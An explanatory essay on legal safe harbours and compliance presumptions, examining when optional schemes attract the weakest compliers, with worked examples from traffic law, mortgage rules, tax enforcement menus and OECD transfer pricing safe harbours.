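# Safe harbours in regulation and the risk that the weakest compliers choose them

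## What is a compliance presumption, and what does it replace?

In law, a safe harbour is a provision that protects people or companies from liability or penalty as long as they meet conditions fixed in advance. Tax codes, mortgage rules, copyright statutes and securities regulations all contain them. An authority then doesn't have to examine each party, but it also doesn't learn what it would have found by doing so. Where joining is optional, the parties with the weakest compliance may be the first to join.

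The usual illustration is a traffic law that prohibits reckless driving without defining it. A court has to decide whether each accused driver was reckless, given the road, the weather and the traffic. Suppose the legislature adds a clause under which nobody driving below 25 miles per hour counts as reckless. The court no longer has to weigh those circumstances for a driver doing 20, but it still does for a driver doing 45, because the clause doesn't apply to her.

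She faces case-by-case review, in which an authority or court judges one party's conduct on its own facts. *Ambacher v. State* (Lipsky, 2023) summarises a 2022 example from the Alaska Court of Appeals. A driver had gone between 70 and 80 miles per hour on a 55 mph road, briefly crossed the median, and failed to pull over for a state trooper's lights and siren. The day was clear, traffic was light, and few pedestrians were about. The court held that the driving was not a gross deviation from the care a reasonable driver would take, so it could not support a finding of recklessness. The same speed in rain outside a school might well have led to the opposite result.

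The 25 mph clause is a compliance presumption, a rule that treats a party as compliant, wholly or provisionally, once it meets conditions fixed in advance. If nobody can overturn the presumption while the driver stays under 25, it is a safe harbour in the strict sense. If the prosecutor can challenge it with evidence, such as that the driver was doing 20 through a crowd while reading a newspaper, it is a rebuttable presumption. Swire (1993), in *Safe Harbors and a Proposal to Improve the Community Reinvestment Act*, describes a safe harbour in general terms as a broad standard that restricts some activity, plus a more specific rule that makes part of that activity legal per se.

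A safe harbour differs from an ordinary speed limit, though the two are easy to confuse. In California, driving faster than 100 mph is an infraction in itself, with a fine of up to $500 on a first conviction. Driving in "willful or wanton disregard" for safety is a separate offence, according to a California Senate bill analysis. A driver who exceeds 100 mph has broken the law, whereas one who exceeds a 25 mph safe harbour has only lost a guarantee of compliance. Susan Morse, a law professor who previously spent eight years as a tax lawyer, stresses this difference in the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) because she saw clients strain to fit inside safe harbours that they had no legal duty to enter.

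### Four grades of legal weight

The label "safe harbour" is a poor guide to how strong a provision's protection is. Black's Law Dictionary, as quoted in Davies (2020), *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, applies it to any provision that "affords protection from liability or penalty". Davies found that the phrase meant a literal refuge for ships until the 1950s, when it became a legal metaphor, and that the US Congress still rarely uses it in the titles of statutory sections. He guesses that judges and agencies do most of the labelling when they interpret vaguely worded statutes. Readers therefore have to judge each provision's weight from its terms, and there are four grades to distinguish: conclusive protection, a rebuttable presumption, evidence that a court may consider, and no weight at all.

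A single rule in American mortgage law contains both of the stronger grades. The CFPB (2013), the US regulator of consumer finance, wrote it under the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires lenders to make what the CFPB summarises as a "reasonable, good faith determination" that the borrower can repay. That requirement is a standard, as "reckless" is. The Act also grants a presumption of compliance for "qualified mortgages", but Congress did not specify whether the presumption was conclusive or rebuttable. The CFPB gave qualified mortgages at ordinary rates a safe harbour and higher-priced ones a rebuttable presumption. HUD, the federal housing department, describes the dividing line as 1.5 percentage points above the average prime offer rate, a benchmark for mortgage rates. The current regulation in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, keeps that figure for ordinary first-lien loans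 and uses 3.5 points for certain others.

Suppose two borrowers on either side of the 1.5-point line have fallen behind, and both believe that the lender never seriously checked whether they could pay. Once the lender shows that the loan qualified, the borrower with the cheaper loan loses that argument, but the other can still bring evidence for it. Higher rates often go with riskier loans, so the rule leaves the dispute open where the borrower is more likely to have a good case.

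Even conclusive protection covers only the liability it names. In 1959 Congress barred unions and employers from agreeing to boycott other firms, but exempted the garment industry, where unions were using such pressure against sweatshops. Davies calls the exemption "a classic safe harbor in everything but name". Courts have since narrowed it. In *Simo v. UNITE* (2003) a federal appeals court held that it shielded unions from charges of unfair labour practice, but not from a claim that they had failed to represent their own members fairly. Another appeals court put contested contract clauses on a "sliding scale", under which a judge faced with an ambiguous clause considers evidence of what the parties intended. Although the unions won both cases, a union relying on the exemption today has more to prove than the 1959 text suggests.

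Medicine offers an example of the third grade. In a malpractice case, a clinical guideline is ordinarily evidence of the standard of care, which the court may weigh against other evidence. In the Vanderbilt Department of Emergency Medicine's *Safe Harbors Research Study*, researchers are working with law faculty on guidelines that could serve as the legal standard of care itself. At that higher grade, a doctor who followed the guideline would have close to a complete answer to the claim, rather than only useful evidence.

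Some apparent protections provide none. According to *How Safe Are Safe Harbors?*, from the trade publication BankersOnline, Shawmut and other banks gave lending data to the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which promised that nobody would use the data or the findings for enforcement. The Justice Department was not a party to that promise, and it used the data in a discrimination case against Shawmut. A party that relies on an assurance therefore needs to know which authorities and private plaintiffs it binds.

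Designers do not always settle the grade of protection at the outset. Swire proposed a safe harbour under the Community Reinvestment Act, which has American regulators review whether banks invest in their local communities. In a shorter piece for bankers, *Lifting CRA's Threat to Mergers*, he wrote that the safe harbour might mean automatic clearance, or might leave the agencies a right to review an application in special conditions.

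### Who receives the protection, and on what proof

Three further choices are independent of legal weight. The first is whether protection is automatic or elective. The 25 mph clause automatically covers every slow driver, including those who have never heard of it. Swire's scheme was elective. A bank would get favourable treatment if it committed substantial money to community development banks and similar investments. The OECD's transfer pricing safe harbours, which concern the prices charged inside a corporate group, are also elective. The distinction is less sharp in practice, since a lender who cannot "elect" qualified status can choose to write only qualified mortgages. Election adds a moment when the party compares its prospects inside and outside the scheme, using knowledge of its own affairs that the authority does not have.

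An authority can publish one set of terms for everybody or agree terms with one party. The US Fish and Wildlife Service makes individual agreements with landowners. The owner takes steps that help an endangered species on the property, and the Service promises not to demand additional conservation work without the owner's consent. When the agreement ends, the owner may return the land to its original condition. Such agreements bring back a good deal of case-by-case review, but the authority considers the particular property before the owner acts instead of afterwards.

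Safe harbours also differ in how a party proves that it qualifies. The mortgage threshold is a formula, which anyone who knows the loan's interest rate can check. American copyright law uses something closer to a checklist for online services, which escape liability for their users' infringements if they follow prescribed steps such as removing material after a proper notice. A third method is a certificate from an outside body that has tested the party against a standard. California's SB 813, a bill on AI, is built around this kind of outside assessment. A certificate can cover things that no formula measures, but the protection is then only as good as the certifier, whom the authority now has to supervise.

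### What each side gains, and what it gives up

Regulated parties want, in Morse's phrase from the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Dark Side of Safe Harbors*, "a good answer, and a certain one". They also save on lawyers. The regulator's gain is that it can act on partial knowledge. It does not need a theory of the whole field, Morse points out, only confidence that the facts inside the line satisfy the law. If most of the cases on an inspector's desk are harmless and look alike, a clause that disposes of them frees her for the hard ones. (This assumes that the clause picks out the harmless cases, which is the point on which such schemes can fail.)

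Swire argues that circumstances favour a safe harbour when transactions are numerous, parties are very unsure how to comply with the standard, and punishing transactions afterwards or clearing them beforehand is expensive. He thought bank regulation met every condition because compliance was costly, banks could not be confident that good conduct would earn them credit, and their merger applications drew protests.

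The drawback is a looser fit to the facts of each case. Legal economists analyse this trade-off as a choice between rules, whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, and standards, whose content an adjudicator supplies afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the court that later judges them. A rule is therefore worth writing when many people do the same thing many times, but rarely when the situation is a one-off. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

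A rule can still be detailed. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when lawmakers supply the detail. A legislature could replace the 25 mph clause with a schedule of speeds for wet roads, dry roads and school hours, all fixed in advance. The limits would suit driving conditions better, but drivers would have more to read.

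*Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (Cauble, 2014) treats safe harbours as hybrids of rule and standard, in the same family as rebuttable and irrebuttable presumptions. Their errors are lopsided. The 25 mph clause can clear a slow driver who was reckless, but on paper it can never convict a fast driver who was careful, because he still gets a hearing. In practice, *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) argues, intermediaries such as employers and compliance departments often treat the line as a prohibition. For example, American securities law has a safe harbour for private offerings to investors above a certain wealth, and issuers mostly exclude less wealthy people even though other provisions allow some sales to them.

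Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model the case where firms know their own compliance costs and the regulator does not. Their example is bank capital. Holding more capital benefits the public, but for some banks the cost exceeds that benefit, and the regulator has to set one requirement for all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public benefit is 10 per bank and the cost is 4 for low-cost banks and 14 for high-cost ones. A mandate gains 6 on each low-cost bank and loses 4 on each high-cost bank, so it is worth imposing if more than 40% of banks are low-cost. With an even split, the average gain is 1 per bank. It would be 3 if only the low-cost banks raised their capital, so the mandate's poor fit with high-cost banks loses an average of 2 per bank.

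A standard can recover some of that information. The regulator announces that it expects due care, infers the banks' costs from what they do, and then sets the requirement. Banks that held too little capital must then pay to adjust, and those that held too much have wasted money. Kotowski and colleagues find that the information is often worth these costs when there are many small banks. But if adjustment is expensive, a single large bank can hold little capital on purpose, knowing that the regulator will not find it worthwhile to force a change later. A rule fixed in advance prevents this.

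The same model shows that a well-priced choice can sort banks by their costs. If a regulator charges 8 to any bank that keeps its capital low, the low-cost banks will spend 4 to avoid the charge and the high-cost banks will pay it. Each bank makes the right choice without disclosing its costs. An optional safe harbour also lets parties sort themselves, but its terms may not sort them in a useful way.

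### Selection, moral hazard and bunching

Adverse selection occurs when the parties with the weakest hidden compliance are the most likely to join an optional scheme, and advantageous selection occurs when those with the strongest are. The compliance must be hidden from the authority, which could otherwise turn the weak compliers away. Moral hazard occurs when a party takes less care after joining because the scheme now protects it.

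Phone screen insurance illustrates the difference between adverse selection and moral hazard. Someone who drops her phone every month buys cover because she knows she will need it, which is adverse selection. Her neighbour was always careful but stops using a protective case once he is insured, which is moral hazard. (A third customer buys cover because he worries about everything, and he keeps the case on, which is advantageous selection.) The first two have much the same claims record, but if the insurer cancelled their policies, she would go on breaking screens at the old rate, while he would go back to using the case. A regulator who finds more violations among protected firms than among others faces the same ambiguity, and the remedies differ. Better screening of applicants would exclude firms that already complied poorly, but it wouldn't stop careful firms from becoming lax once protected.

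Bunching means that parties cluster just inside a rule's line. Morse's example is a government that tells lobbyists it will ask no questions about food and drink for an official up to $10. Lobbyists will then tend to spend $10, "no more and no less". They do this because the chance of a penalty jumps from zero to something above zero at the line, and Morse had already argued in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016) that behaviour converges there. A lobbyist who used to spend $30 may cut back, and one who used to buy a $4 coffee may spend more.

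## When does an optional safe harbour attract the weakest compliers?

When a safe harbour is elective, a firm will join if joining costs less than staying out. Let q stand for the quality of the firm's compliance, which is hidden from the authority. Joining costs Q(q), which covers any fee, the work of meeting the conditions, and whatever business the firm gives up to meet them. Staying out costs R, the lawyers, paperwork and delay of case-by-case review, plus S(q), the sanctions that the firm expects from review. (S is an average, so a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 400 counts as 40.) The gain from joining is then

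G(q) = R + S(q) − Q(q)

and the firm joins if G(q) is above zero.

Selection is adverse if G falls as q rises, and advantageous if G rises. Expected sanctions shrink as compliance improves, because a reviewer will find less wrong at a careful firm. This alone would give weak firms the most to gain from the safe harbour. Better firms can gain more only if qualifying costs them less, by a wider margin than the difference in expected sanctions.

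In an invented example, review costs each of three firms 20. The strong firm expects no sanctions, the middling firm expects sanctions of 10, and the weak firm expects sanctions of 40.

| | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying out (R + S) | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Gain if joining costs a flat 25 | −5 | 5 | 35 |
| Gain if joining costs a flat 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of passing a test | 15 | 35 | 70 |
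| Gain if joining requires the test | 5 | −5 | −10 |

At a flat price of 25, the middling and weak firms join. The strong firm stays out because joining would only spare it a review that costs 20. The test instead attracts only the strong firm.

At a flat price of 10 all three join, so a membership list would show no selection. But the weak firm gains five times as much as the strong one, and the strong firm would be the first to leave if the price rose. The strong firm would also leave if the authority streamlined its reviews and R fell from 20 to 8, because it would then be paying 10 to avoid a cost of 8. The other two would still gain from joining. Cheaper review is good in itself, but in this model it removes a fully compliant firm's only reason to join.

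A safe harbour can attract weak firms most even when its test is harder for them to pass. Suppose passing costs three firms 15, 20 and 40, from strongest to weakest. The weakest firm pays nearly three times as much as the strongest but still gains the most (20, against 10 and 5), because it escapes sanctions of 40. If the authority adds an application fee of 12, only the weakest firm joins.

### Lemons, signals and menus

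Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, gave the classic account of adverse selection, using second-hand cars. Owners know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars fetch the same price and the owners of good ones tend not to sell. In his numerical example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars below 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of cars above 0.75 withdraw too, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price. The same happens at every price, so no cars trade.

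Akerlof saw the same pattern in medical insurance for people over 65. As premiums rise, the people who still buy insurance are increasingly sure they will need it. An authority that responded to weak joiners by raising a flat entry fee would worsen the problem by driving away the stronger firms first. In the three-firm example, every firm joins at a fee of 10, the strong firm stays out at 25, and only the weak firm joins at 35.

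This selection problem is harder to notice in safe harbours than in insurance. An insurer whose customers are all bad risks loses money and stops selling. A regulator doesn't face such losses, so a scheme full of weak compliers can run for years and look popular. The exception is a scheme whose badge impresses customers. If customers judge members by the average, each weak entrant makes the badge less valuable to strong firms, which may then drop out, much as good cars leave a used-car market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

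A test that only strong firms find worth taking is a signal in the sense of Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) describes signals as observable and costly actions by which informed people credibly convey what they know. The critical assumption, according to the reference article *Signalling (economics)*, is that signalling costs tend to be lower for more productive people. For example, a degree may take an able student less effort than a weaker one.

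Spence's condition is easier to meet in hiring than in regulation. A degree earns roughly the same starting wage for anyone who holds it, so a difference in the cost of getting one can be enough to sort applicants. A safe harbour is worth more to a weak firm than to a strong one, so the weak firm's extra cost of qualifying must also outweigh its extra benefit.

The side without the information can also do the sorting. As the Academy describes Stiglitz's contribution, it can offer a menu of contracts and learn about people from what they pick. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) is the standard reference for insurance. An insurer might sell a cheap policy with a large excess alongside an expensive one with full cover. Drivers who seldom crash take the excess, and drivers who often crash pay for full cover. The careful drivers lose out because they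 go without cover that they would have bought at a fair price. An elective safe harbour is a menu with two options, and strong firms can lose out in a similar way. In the example, the strong firm spends 15 on a test that would be unnecessary if the authority could see how well the firm complied.

Menus also work less well when people can add to their choice in private. In a model by Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, insurers and customers decide what to disclose. High-risk and low-risk customers buy the same basic policy, but the high-risk ones top it up with an undisclosed second contract. A regulator who wants to learn from firms' choices therefore needs to know what other protection they have, such as a parent company's promise to cover their fines.

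A cautious firm may both comply well and value certainty beyond the sanctions it expects to avoid. Suppose the strong firm's directors would pay 12 for certainty and the other two firms would pay nothing. The strong firm now joins at the flat price of 25, but it would gain more than the weak firm only if it valued certainty at over 40 more than the weak firm does. A little caution among good firms can therefore improve the mix of members, but making selection advantageous takes much more.

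### Letting taxpayers choose how the law is enforced

Raskolnikov (2009), in *Revealing Choices*, proposed a menu of this kind for the whole American income tax. He divides taxpayers into "gamers", who pay only as much as expected penalties make worthwhile, and everyone else, who may pay out of duty, habit, reciprocity or shame. Each taxpayer would choose between two regimes when filing a return. The deterrence regime would keep today's rights and procedures, perhaps with much higher fines. The compliance regime would have low fines but unattractive conditions, which might include binding arbitration and a presumption that the tax authority (the IRS) is right unless clear and convincing evidence shows otherwise.

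Airlines used a similar device when they sold cheap tickets only to people who stayed over a Saturday night. Holidaymakers didn't mind the condition, but business travellers paid higher fares to get home for the weekend. Likewise, someone who never takes aggressive tax positions gives up little by agreeing to lose most disputes over them.

Raskolnikov requires that the conditions burden gamers substantially more than other taxpayers, burden gamers enough to keep them in the deterrence regime despite its higher fines, and be understandable to millions of people. In the joining condition, the first two requirements mean that G must be lower for gamers than for others and below zero for gamers.

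He breaks a taxpayer's expected payment into parts:

EP = PA × PD × PC × T × (1 + PF × f)

T is the unpaid tax and f is the fine as a share of T. PA is the chance of an audit, PD the chance that the auditor spots the problem, PC the chance that the IRS then wins the tax, and PF the chance that it wins the fine as well.

The formula helps show which taxpayers the menu would and wouldn't sort. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people each underpay by $100,000. The IRS has a 5% chance of auditing either return and finding the problem, and when it wins the tax, it also wins the fine half the time. Fines are 100% of the unpaid tax in the deterrence regime and 20% in the compliance regime. The first person is an avoider with an arguable legal position, who loses 40% of disputes in an ordinary court but practically all of them under the pro-government presumption. He expects to pay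 $3,000 in the deterrence regime and $5,500 in the compliance regime, so he chooses the deterrence regime, as Raskolnikov intends. The second is an evader who hid the income. She has no legal argument, so the IRS wins against her in either regime. She expects to pay $7,500 in the deterrence regime and $5,500 in the compliance regime, so she chooses the compliance regime for its lower fines.

Raskolnikov says that this problem has no perfect solution. He expects taxpayers to separate only partially, with mostly gamers in the deterrence regime and a mixture in the more lenient compliance regime. To reduce the number of evaders in the compliance regime, he would exclude some groups from it, such as people who file no return and workers paid in cash (whose compliance rate he gives as 13%). He would also bar anyone found guilty of evasion from choosing it in future.

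Zelenak (2009), in *Tax Enforcement for Gamers*, replied that these exclusions undercut the case for the scheme. Much higher fines were supposed to be politically acceptable because only people who chose them would face them, but that argument fails for people the government assigns to the harsher regime. If the public would accept special fines for likely evaders anyway, Congress could add those fines to the existing system.

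He also thought the government had already found a less drastic way to separate one important group of gamers. Regulations from 2003 required anyone using a "reportable transaction", a category that included most tax shelters, to attach a statement about it to their return. Promoters also had to disclose the shelters and keep lists of investors for the IRS. Shelter users therefore identified themselves, while ordinary taxpayers kept their access to the courts. Unlike the disclosure rules, Raskolnikov's menu would reach avoiders who don't use shelters, but neither approach does much about people who just lie.

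Zelenak seems right that the evaders are no reason to prefer the menu. The difficulty applies well beyond tax. A condition deters only firms whose weakness makes it expensive to meet. If a safe harbour requires a complete file of safety tests, firms that run few tests will find it costly, but firms that invent their results may meet it more cheaply than honest firms.

### When adverse selection does no harm

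Some schemes are designed to attract only violators. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who have committed a harmful act and can either report it and pay a fixed sanction r, or keep quiet and face examination with probability p and a sanction s if examined. A violator reports if r is no more than ps. With a 10% chance of examination and a sanction of 1,000, setting r at 100 leads every violator to report. It doesn't make the violation more tempting, since the violator expects to pay 100 either way.

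The authority saves money because it does not have to examine firms that have confessed. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, 300 of them violators, and each examination costs 50. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 10% of all firms, which costs 5,000. With self-reporting, the 300 violators confess and the authority examines 10% of the other 700, which costs 3,500. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any enforcement scheme that examines at least some firms and lacks self-reporting, there is a scheme with self-reporting that produces the same conduct more cheaply.

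In an extension of the model, acts differ in how much harm they do. The sanction for a reported act then rises with its harm, up to a maximum for the worst acts. The authority most often examines people who report having done nothing. It never examines those who confess to the worst acts, because nobody would falsely confess to an act that carries the highest sanction.

A weak firm that joins a safe harbour at a flat price of 25 gets a much better deal than Kaplow and Shavell's violator. It pays 25 instead of an expected 60, and keeps the saving whether or not it improves. Their scheme can attract violators without rewarding them because those who enter pay what they would have expected to pay outside. A flat price can't match the expected sanction of every firm when those sanctions differ, and if firms don't have to disclose what they have done, the regulator has no basis for charging each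 one the right amount.

Even self-reporting has limits. The authority has to pay to process every confession instead of only the cases it would have caught. In the example it saves an average of 5 in examinations for each violator, so the scheme loses money if handling each additional case costs more than about 5.6. Self-reporting may also save no examinations. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a police officer watching a road has to stay there even if some drivers announce in advance that they will speed. And some firms cannot report a violation because they do not know they have broken a rule. They may be unaware, for instance, that a chemical they use is regulated.

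A safe harbour that requires too little of weak firms can still be worthwhile if the authority keeps the staff it frees and puts them to good use elsewhere. Suppose that review would prevent harm of 50 at the weak firm and 12 at the middling one. If both join the safe harbour, the authority no longer prevents that harm of 62, but it can carry out two reviews elsewhere. If each of those prevents harm of 40 in another industry, the public is 18 better off. If the legislature instead responds to the lighter caseload by cutting the inspection budget, the public bears the harm of 62 and saves only two salaries.

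The authority can also learn from which firms stay out. Under the test, the middling and weak firms stay out, and the authority can send its reviewers to them. Under the flat price of 25, only the strong firm stays out, so the authority reviews the firm that least needs it and has promised not to review the others. If the authority worked this out, a rebuttable presumption would at least let it act on what it had learned, which is a reason to prefer one wherever the price of entry is the same for every firm.

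A firm's decision to stay out is weaker evidence about its compliance if firms also stay out for unrelated reasons. Raskolnikov worries that some honest taxpayers would refuse on principle to give up a right to trial, and would end up among the gamers. Small firms may stay outside a safe harbour because they have never heard of it.

If the authority acts on the inference, it also changes who joins. Suppose it reviews non-members of the test scheme more aggressively and expected sanctions rise by 60%, to 16 for the middling firm and 64 for the weak one. All three firms now gain from taking the test, the best firm by 5, the middling firm by 1 and the weak firm by 14. The scheme had attracted only the best firm, but it no longer filters anyone out, and the weak firm has the most to gain from joining.

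Whether that is bad depends on what the weak firm spends the 70 on to pass. If it can pass only by repairing its procedures, the scheme has worked, because the firm is no longer weak when it joins. If it spends the 70 on consultants who coach it through the test and change nothing else, the firm is still weak, and the authority has promised not to inspect it even though it needed inspection most.

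### How to test for selection

The simplest test is to compare the violations of joiners and non-joiners before anyone joined. If the joiners already had more violations in the years before the scheme opened, its protection can't have caused the difference. The records should predate the scheme's announcement, since some firms will improve their compliance to qualify. The comparison should also be between firms that look alike to the authority. Large firms, for example, may both join more often and have more violations simply because they do more business, and an authority that can see their size can adjust its terms for it.

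Insurance researchers have a standard test for such differences, now known as the positive correlation test, which Chiappori and Salanié (2000) presented in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*. It checks whether people who choose more cover also have more claims than others who look the same to the insurer. An analyst fits one equation to predict each customer's choice of cover and another to predict claims, using everything the insurer could observe. If customers who bought more cover than predicted also tend to have more claims than predicted, they probably knew something the insurer didn't, or took less care once they had the cover.

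When the insurance test is applied to a safe harbour, membership takes the place of cover and violations take the place of claims. Policyholders have a reason to report their own losses, but an authority has to look for violations, and under a safe harbour it promises members less scrutiny. If 30 of 100 members and 15 of 100 non-members are in violation, an authority that catches 10% of the violators among members and 40% among non-members will record 3 violations among members and 6 among non-members. Members would appear to violate half as often as non-members, although they actually violate twice as often. The test therefore needs an outcome measured the same way for both groups, such as random audit results or accident records.

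Evidence from insurance gives a regulator no strong reason to assume that an optional scheme has attracted the worst firms, or that it hasn't. In *Asymmetric information in insurance*, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues showed that a positive correlation between coverage and risk should appear under much more general assumptions than earlier models had made, and they found one in French data. But Cohen and Siegelman reviewed the empirical studies in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* and concluded that the correlation appears in some markets and pools of policies but not in others.

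A result of zero is also hard to interpret, because bad risks and cautious customers can cancel each other out. Gan, Huang and Mayer, in *A Simple Test of Private Information in the Insurance Markets with Heterogeneous Insurance Demand*, argue that the correlation test fails when people differ in their attitudes to risk. Their alternative allows for unobserved types of customer with different risk preferences, and they apply it to long-term care insurance, where earlier work had found direct evidence of private information. An average can also hide other kinds of variation. A later article with the same main title as Chiappori and Salanié's, *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, found that in Medigap, the private insurance that supplements American Medicare, the link between risk and cover differed by type of cover, level of risk and the customer's circumstances. Maliar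 and Salanié, in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, observe that most of the literature assumes a single constant correlation, and use machine learning to let it vary. In a safe harbour, weak firms might be the most likely to join among small companies and strong firms among large ones, and a single figure for the whole scheme could then be zero.

A positive correlation between joining a safe harbour and violating the rules can come from moral hazard as well as selection, and records from before and after entry can help separate the two. Suppose that future joiners had 12 violations per 100 random inspections before the scheme and other firms had 8, and that afterwards the figures are 15 and 7. The initial gap of 4 is selection, and its growth to 8 looks like moral hazard. This reading assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without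 the scheme. That is doubtful if firms join when they expect more violations, since their records would have got worse anyway.

An authority can use a lottery to separate which firms want a safe harbour from how its protection affects their conduct. It invites applications and protects half the applicants at random. Neither the unsuccessful applicants nor the firms that never applied have protection, so comparing them shows what sort of firm wants it. The effect of protection on conduct is the difference between successful and unsuccessful applicants, since both groups wanted it.

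If a lottery is not possible, researchers can compare regions that have different entry prices but are otherwise similar. Members get the same protection whatever they paid, so a difference in their compliance suggests a difference in who joined. If there is adverse selection, members in the more expensive region should comply worse.

Selection and moral hazard can overlap in a single firm. A company with an excellent record may join a safe harbour because it intends to cut its compliance budget once nobody is checking. It would look like an advantageous recruit based on its record, and its later decline would look like moral hazard in a before-and-after comparison. Both readings would be accurate, but they would leave out the company's reason for joining, which a check of its record on entry would not have revealed.

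## Do taxpayers elect a published safe harbour only when it lowers their tax?

A firm may join a tax safe harbour because the published rule lowers its tax bill, which has little to do with how well it complies. This is easiest to see in transfer pricing, the setting of prices for dealings between companies in the same group.

Suppose a software group's Indian subsidiary writes code for the American parent and has no other customer. The group can put almost any price on that code, and a lower price moves profit from India to the United States. Tax authorities therefore insist on the arm's length price, which is the price that unrelated companies would have agreed. To find it, the subsidiary's advisers usually look for independent firms that do similar work, calculate what those firms earn, and argue that the subsidiary should earn about the same. An inspector may answer that the chosen firms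 are smaller or bear more risk. Lewis (2012), in *Safe at Last?*, describes the rules as embodying "more principle than precision" and adds that two countries can end up taxing the same profit.

An elective safe harbour lets a subsidiary use a published profit margin instead of searching for comparable firms. The tax authority announces that it will accept a margin of, say, 5% on sales from any routine subsidiary below a certain size. A subsidiary that reports 5% then has to show only that it is eligible. This binds only the authority that announced it, so the tax authority in the parent's country may still object that 5% is too much profit to leave abroad.

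### How the OECD came round

American officials had rejected the idea long before the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose transfer pricing guidelines many countries follow. Lewis quotes Stanley Surrey, a Treasury official, who wrote in 1968 that a "mechanical safe haven" appealed to tax administrators as much as to the taxpayers asking for one, but nobody had worked out a satisfactory version. In a 1988 study, the Treasury and the IRS objected that safe harbours "generally would serve only to reduce tax liability". In 1993 the IRS tried an elective scheme for dealings in which either party had gross receipts below $10 million, and dropped it a year later. The IRS would have needed extra provisions to stop large companies from abusing the scheme, and it feared that both sides would give the published margins too much weight in cases the scheme didn't cover. Foreign governments had also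 complained that firms might report too much income in the United States and too little abroad.

That last complaint is the opposite of the 1988 objection, but both can be right. Profit that leaves one country's tax base should appear in another's, so the group's preference depends on the tax rates in both countries. If the subsidiary's country taxes at 20% and the parent's at 30%, the group gains by reporting more profit in the subsidiary than an arm's length price would give. It gains from a low margin in the subsidiary only if the remaining profit is taxed at a lower rate elsewhere or not at all.

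In its 1995 guidelines the OECD did not recommend safe harbours, partly because they might distort firms' pricing and cost governments revenue, but countries adopted them anyway. When the OECD later surveyed 33 jurisdictions, 27 had some measure to simplify transfer pricing, mostly for small and medium-sized firms, according to International Tax Review's *Comments on OECD report focus on safe harbours*. Many of these measures only reduced paperwork and did not fix a price. The OECD's *Revised Section E on Safe Harbours in Chapter IV* (2013) then replaced the old advice. It reports that tax administrations and taxpayers generally viewed such rules favourably where governments had targeted them carefully. This is fairly thin evidence, because the rules reduce work for both groups, and their approval does not measure the effect on revenue.

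The OECD also qualified its new support. It favoured safe harbours for small taxpayers and simple, low-risk transactions, and encouraged pairs of countries to agree on them, but thought them unlikely to work for complex or high-risk cases.

### The lesser of two amounts

The OECD recommended making safe harbours elective, so that a firm with unusually low profits would not have to declare income it had not earned. In paragraph 4.111 it also warned that firms given this choice may pay tax only on the lesser of the safe-harbour amount and the arm's length amount.

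Suppose three firms each have sales of 1,000, and a careful review would find arm's length margins of 3%, 5% and 8%. The table shows each firm's taxable profit if it chose the lower of its arm's length profit and the safe harbour profit.

| | 3% firm | 5% firm | 8% firm | Total tax base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 30 | 50 | 80 | 160 |
| Elective margin of 5% | 30 | 50 | 50 | 130 |
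| Compulsory margin of 5% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Elective margin of 8% | 30 | 50 | 80 | 160 |

A margin of 5% is close to the average of the three, but the government still loses 30 from its tax base because the 8% firm uses the margin while the 3% firm uses the ordinary rules. Making the margin compulsory recovers 20 of the 30 by overtaxing the 3% firm. An elective margin of 8% removes the loss, but then no firm can lower its tax by joining. The 8% firm might still join to save the cost of defending its price, but the other two would join only if that saving were very large.

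Those compliance costs can change the result a good deal. Suppose the tax rate is 25% and each firm spends 6 on finding and defending its arm's length price. At an elective margin of 5%, the 3% firm now joins too, because it pays 5 more in tax but saves 6 in compliance costs. The tax base is 150, so the shortfall in the base shrinks from 30 to 10. At a margin of 7%, the 5% and 8% firms join and the 3% firm stays out, which gives a tax base of 170. That is more than a perfect review of all three firms would have produced, and both firms that joined are still better off.

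A firm may well elect a safe harbour that raises its tax if the extra tax is less than what it saves on advisers and disputes. This is most likely for small firms, whose paperwork can cost more than the tax at stake. For a large group, the tax at stake is usually far more than the cost of the paperwork. The OECD's preference for small taxpayers therefore makes sense for both revenue and administrative reasons. The OECD also suggested that a safe harbour might attract small firms that had assumed nobody would check their prices.

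Lewis reads the 1988 American study as a worry about adverse selection. The selection was adverse for the Treasury, which stood to lose money, but the joiners need not have hidden anything. Suppose the 8% firm above reports honestly, while another 8% firm already sets its prices to report only 5%. If the authority has a one-in-ten chance of catching the second firm and collecting the missing tax of 7.5 plus an equal fine, joining saves that firm an average of 1.5, while the honest firm saves 7.5. The more compliant firm gains more from joining, so the selection is advantageous in the sense of the previous section, but the government loses more revenue on that firm than on the cheat.

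A rebuttable presumption doesn't solve the problem if only the taxpayer can rebut it. The OECD describes a system in which the authority sets a target price and a taxpayer may prove that its own price is at arm's length. The 3% firm would bring its evidence and the 8% firm would accept the target price, so the tax base would again be 130. To recover the missing 30, the authority would also need the right to bring evidence, and would have to investigate the firms that had accepted the target price.

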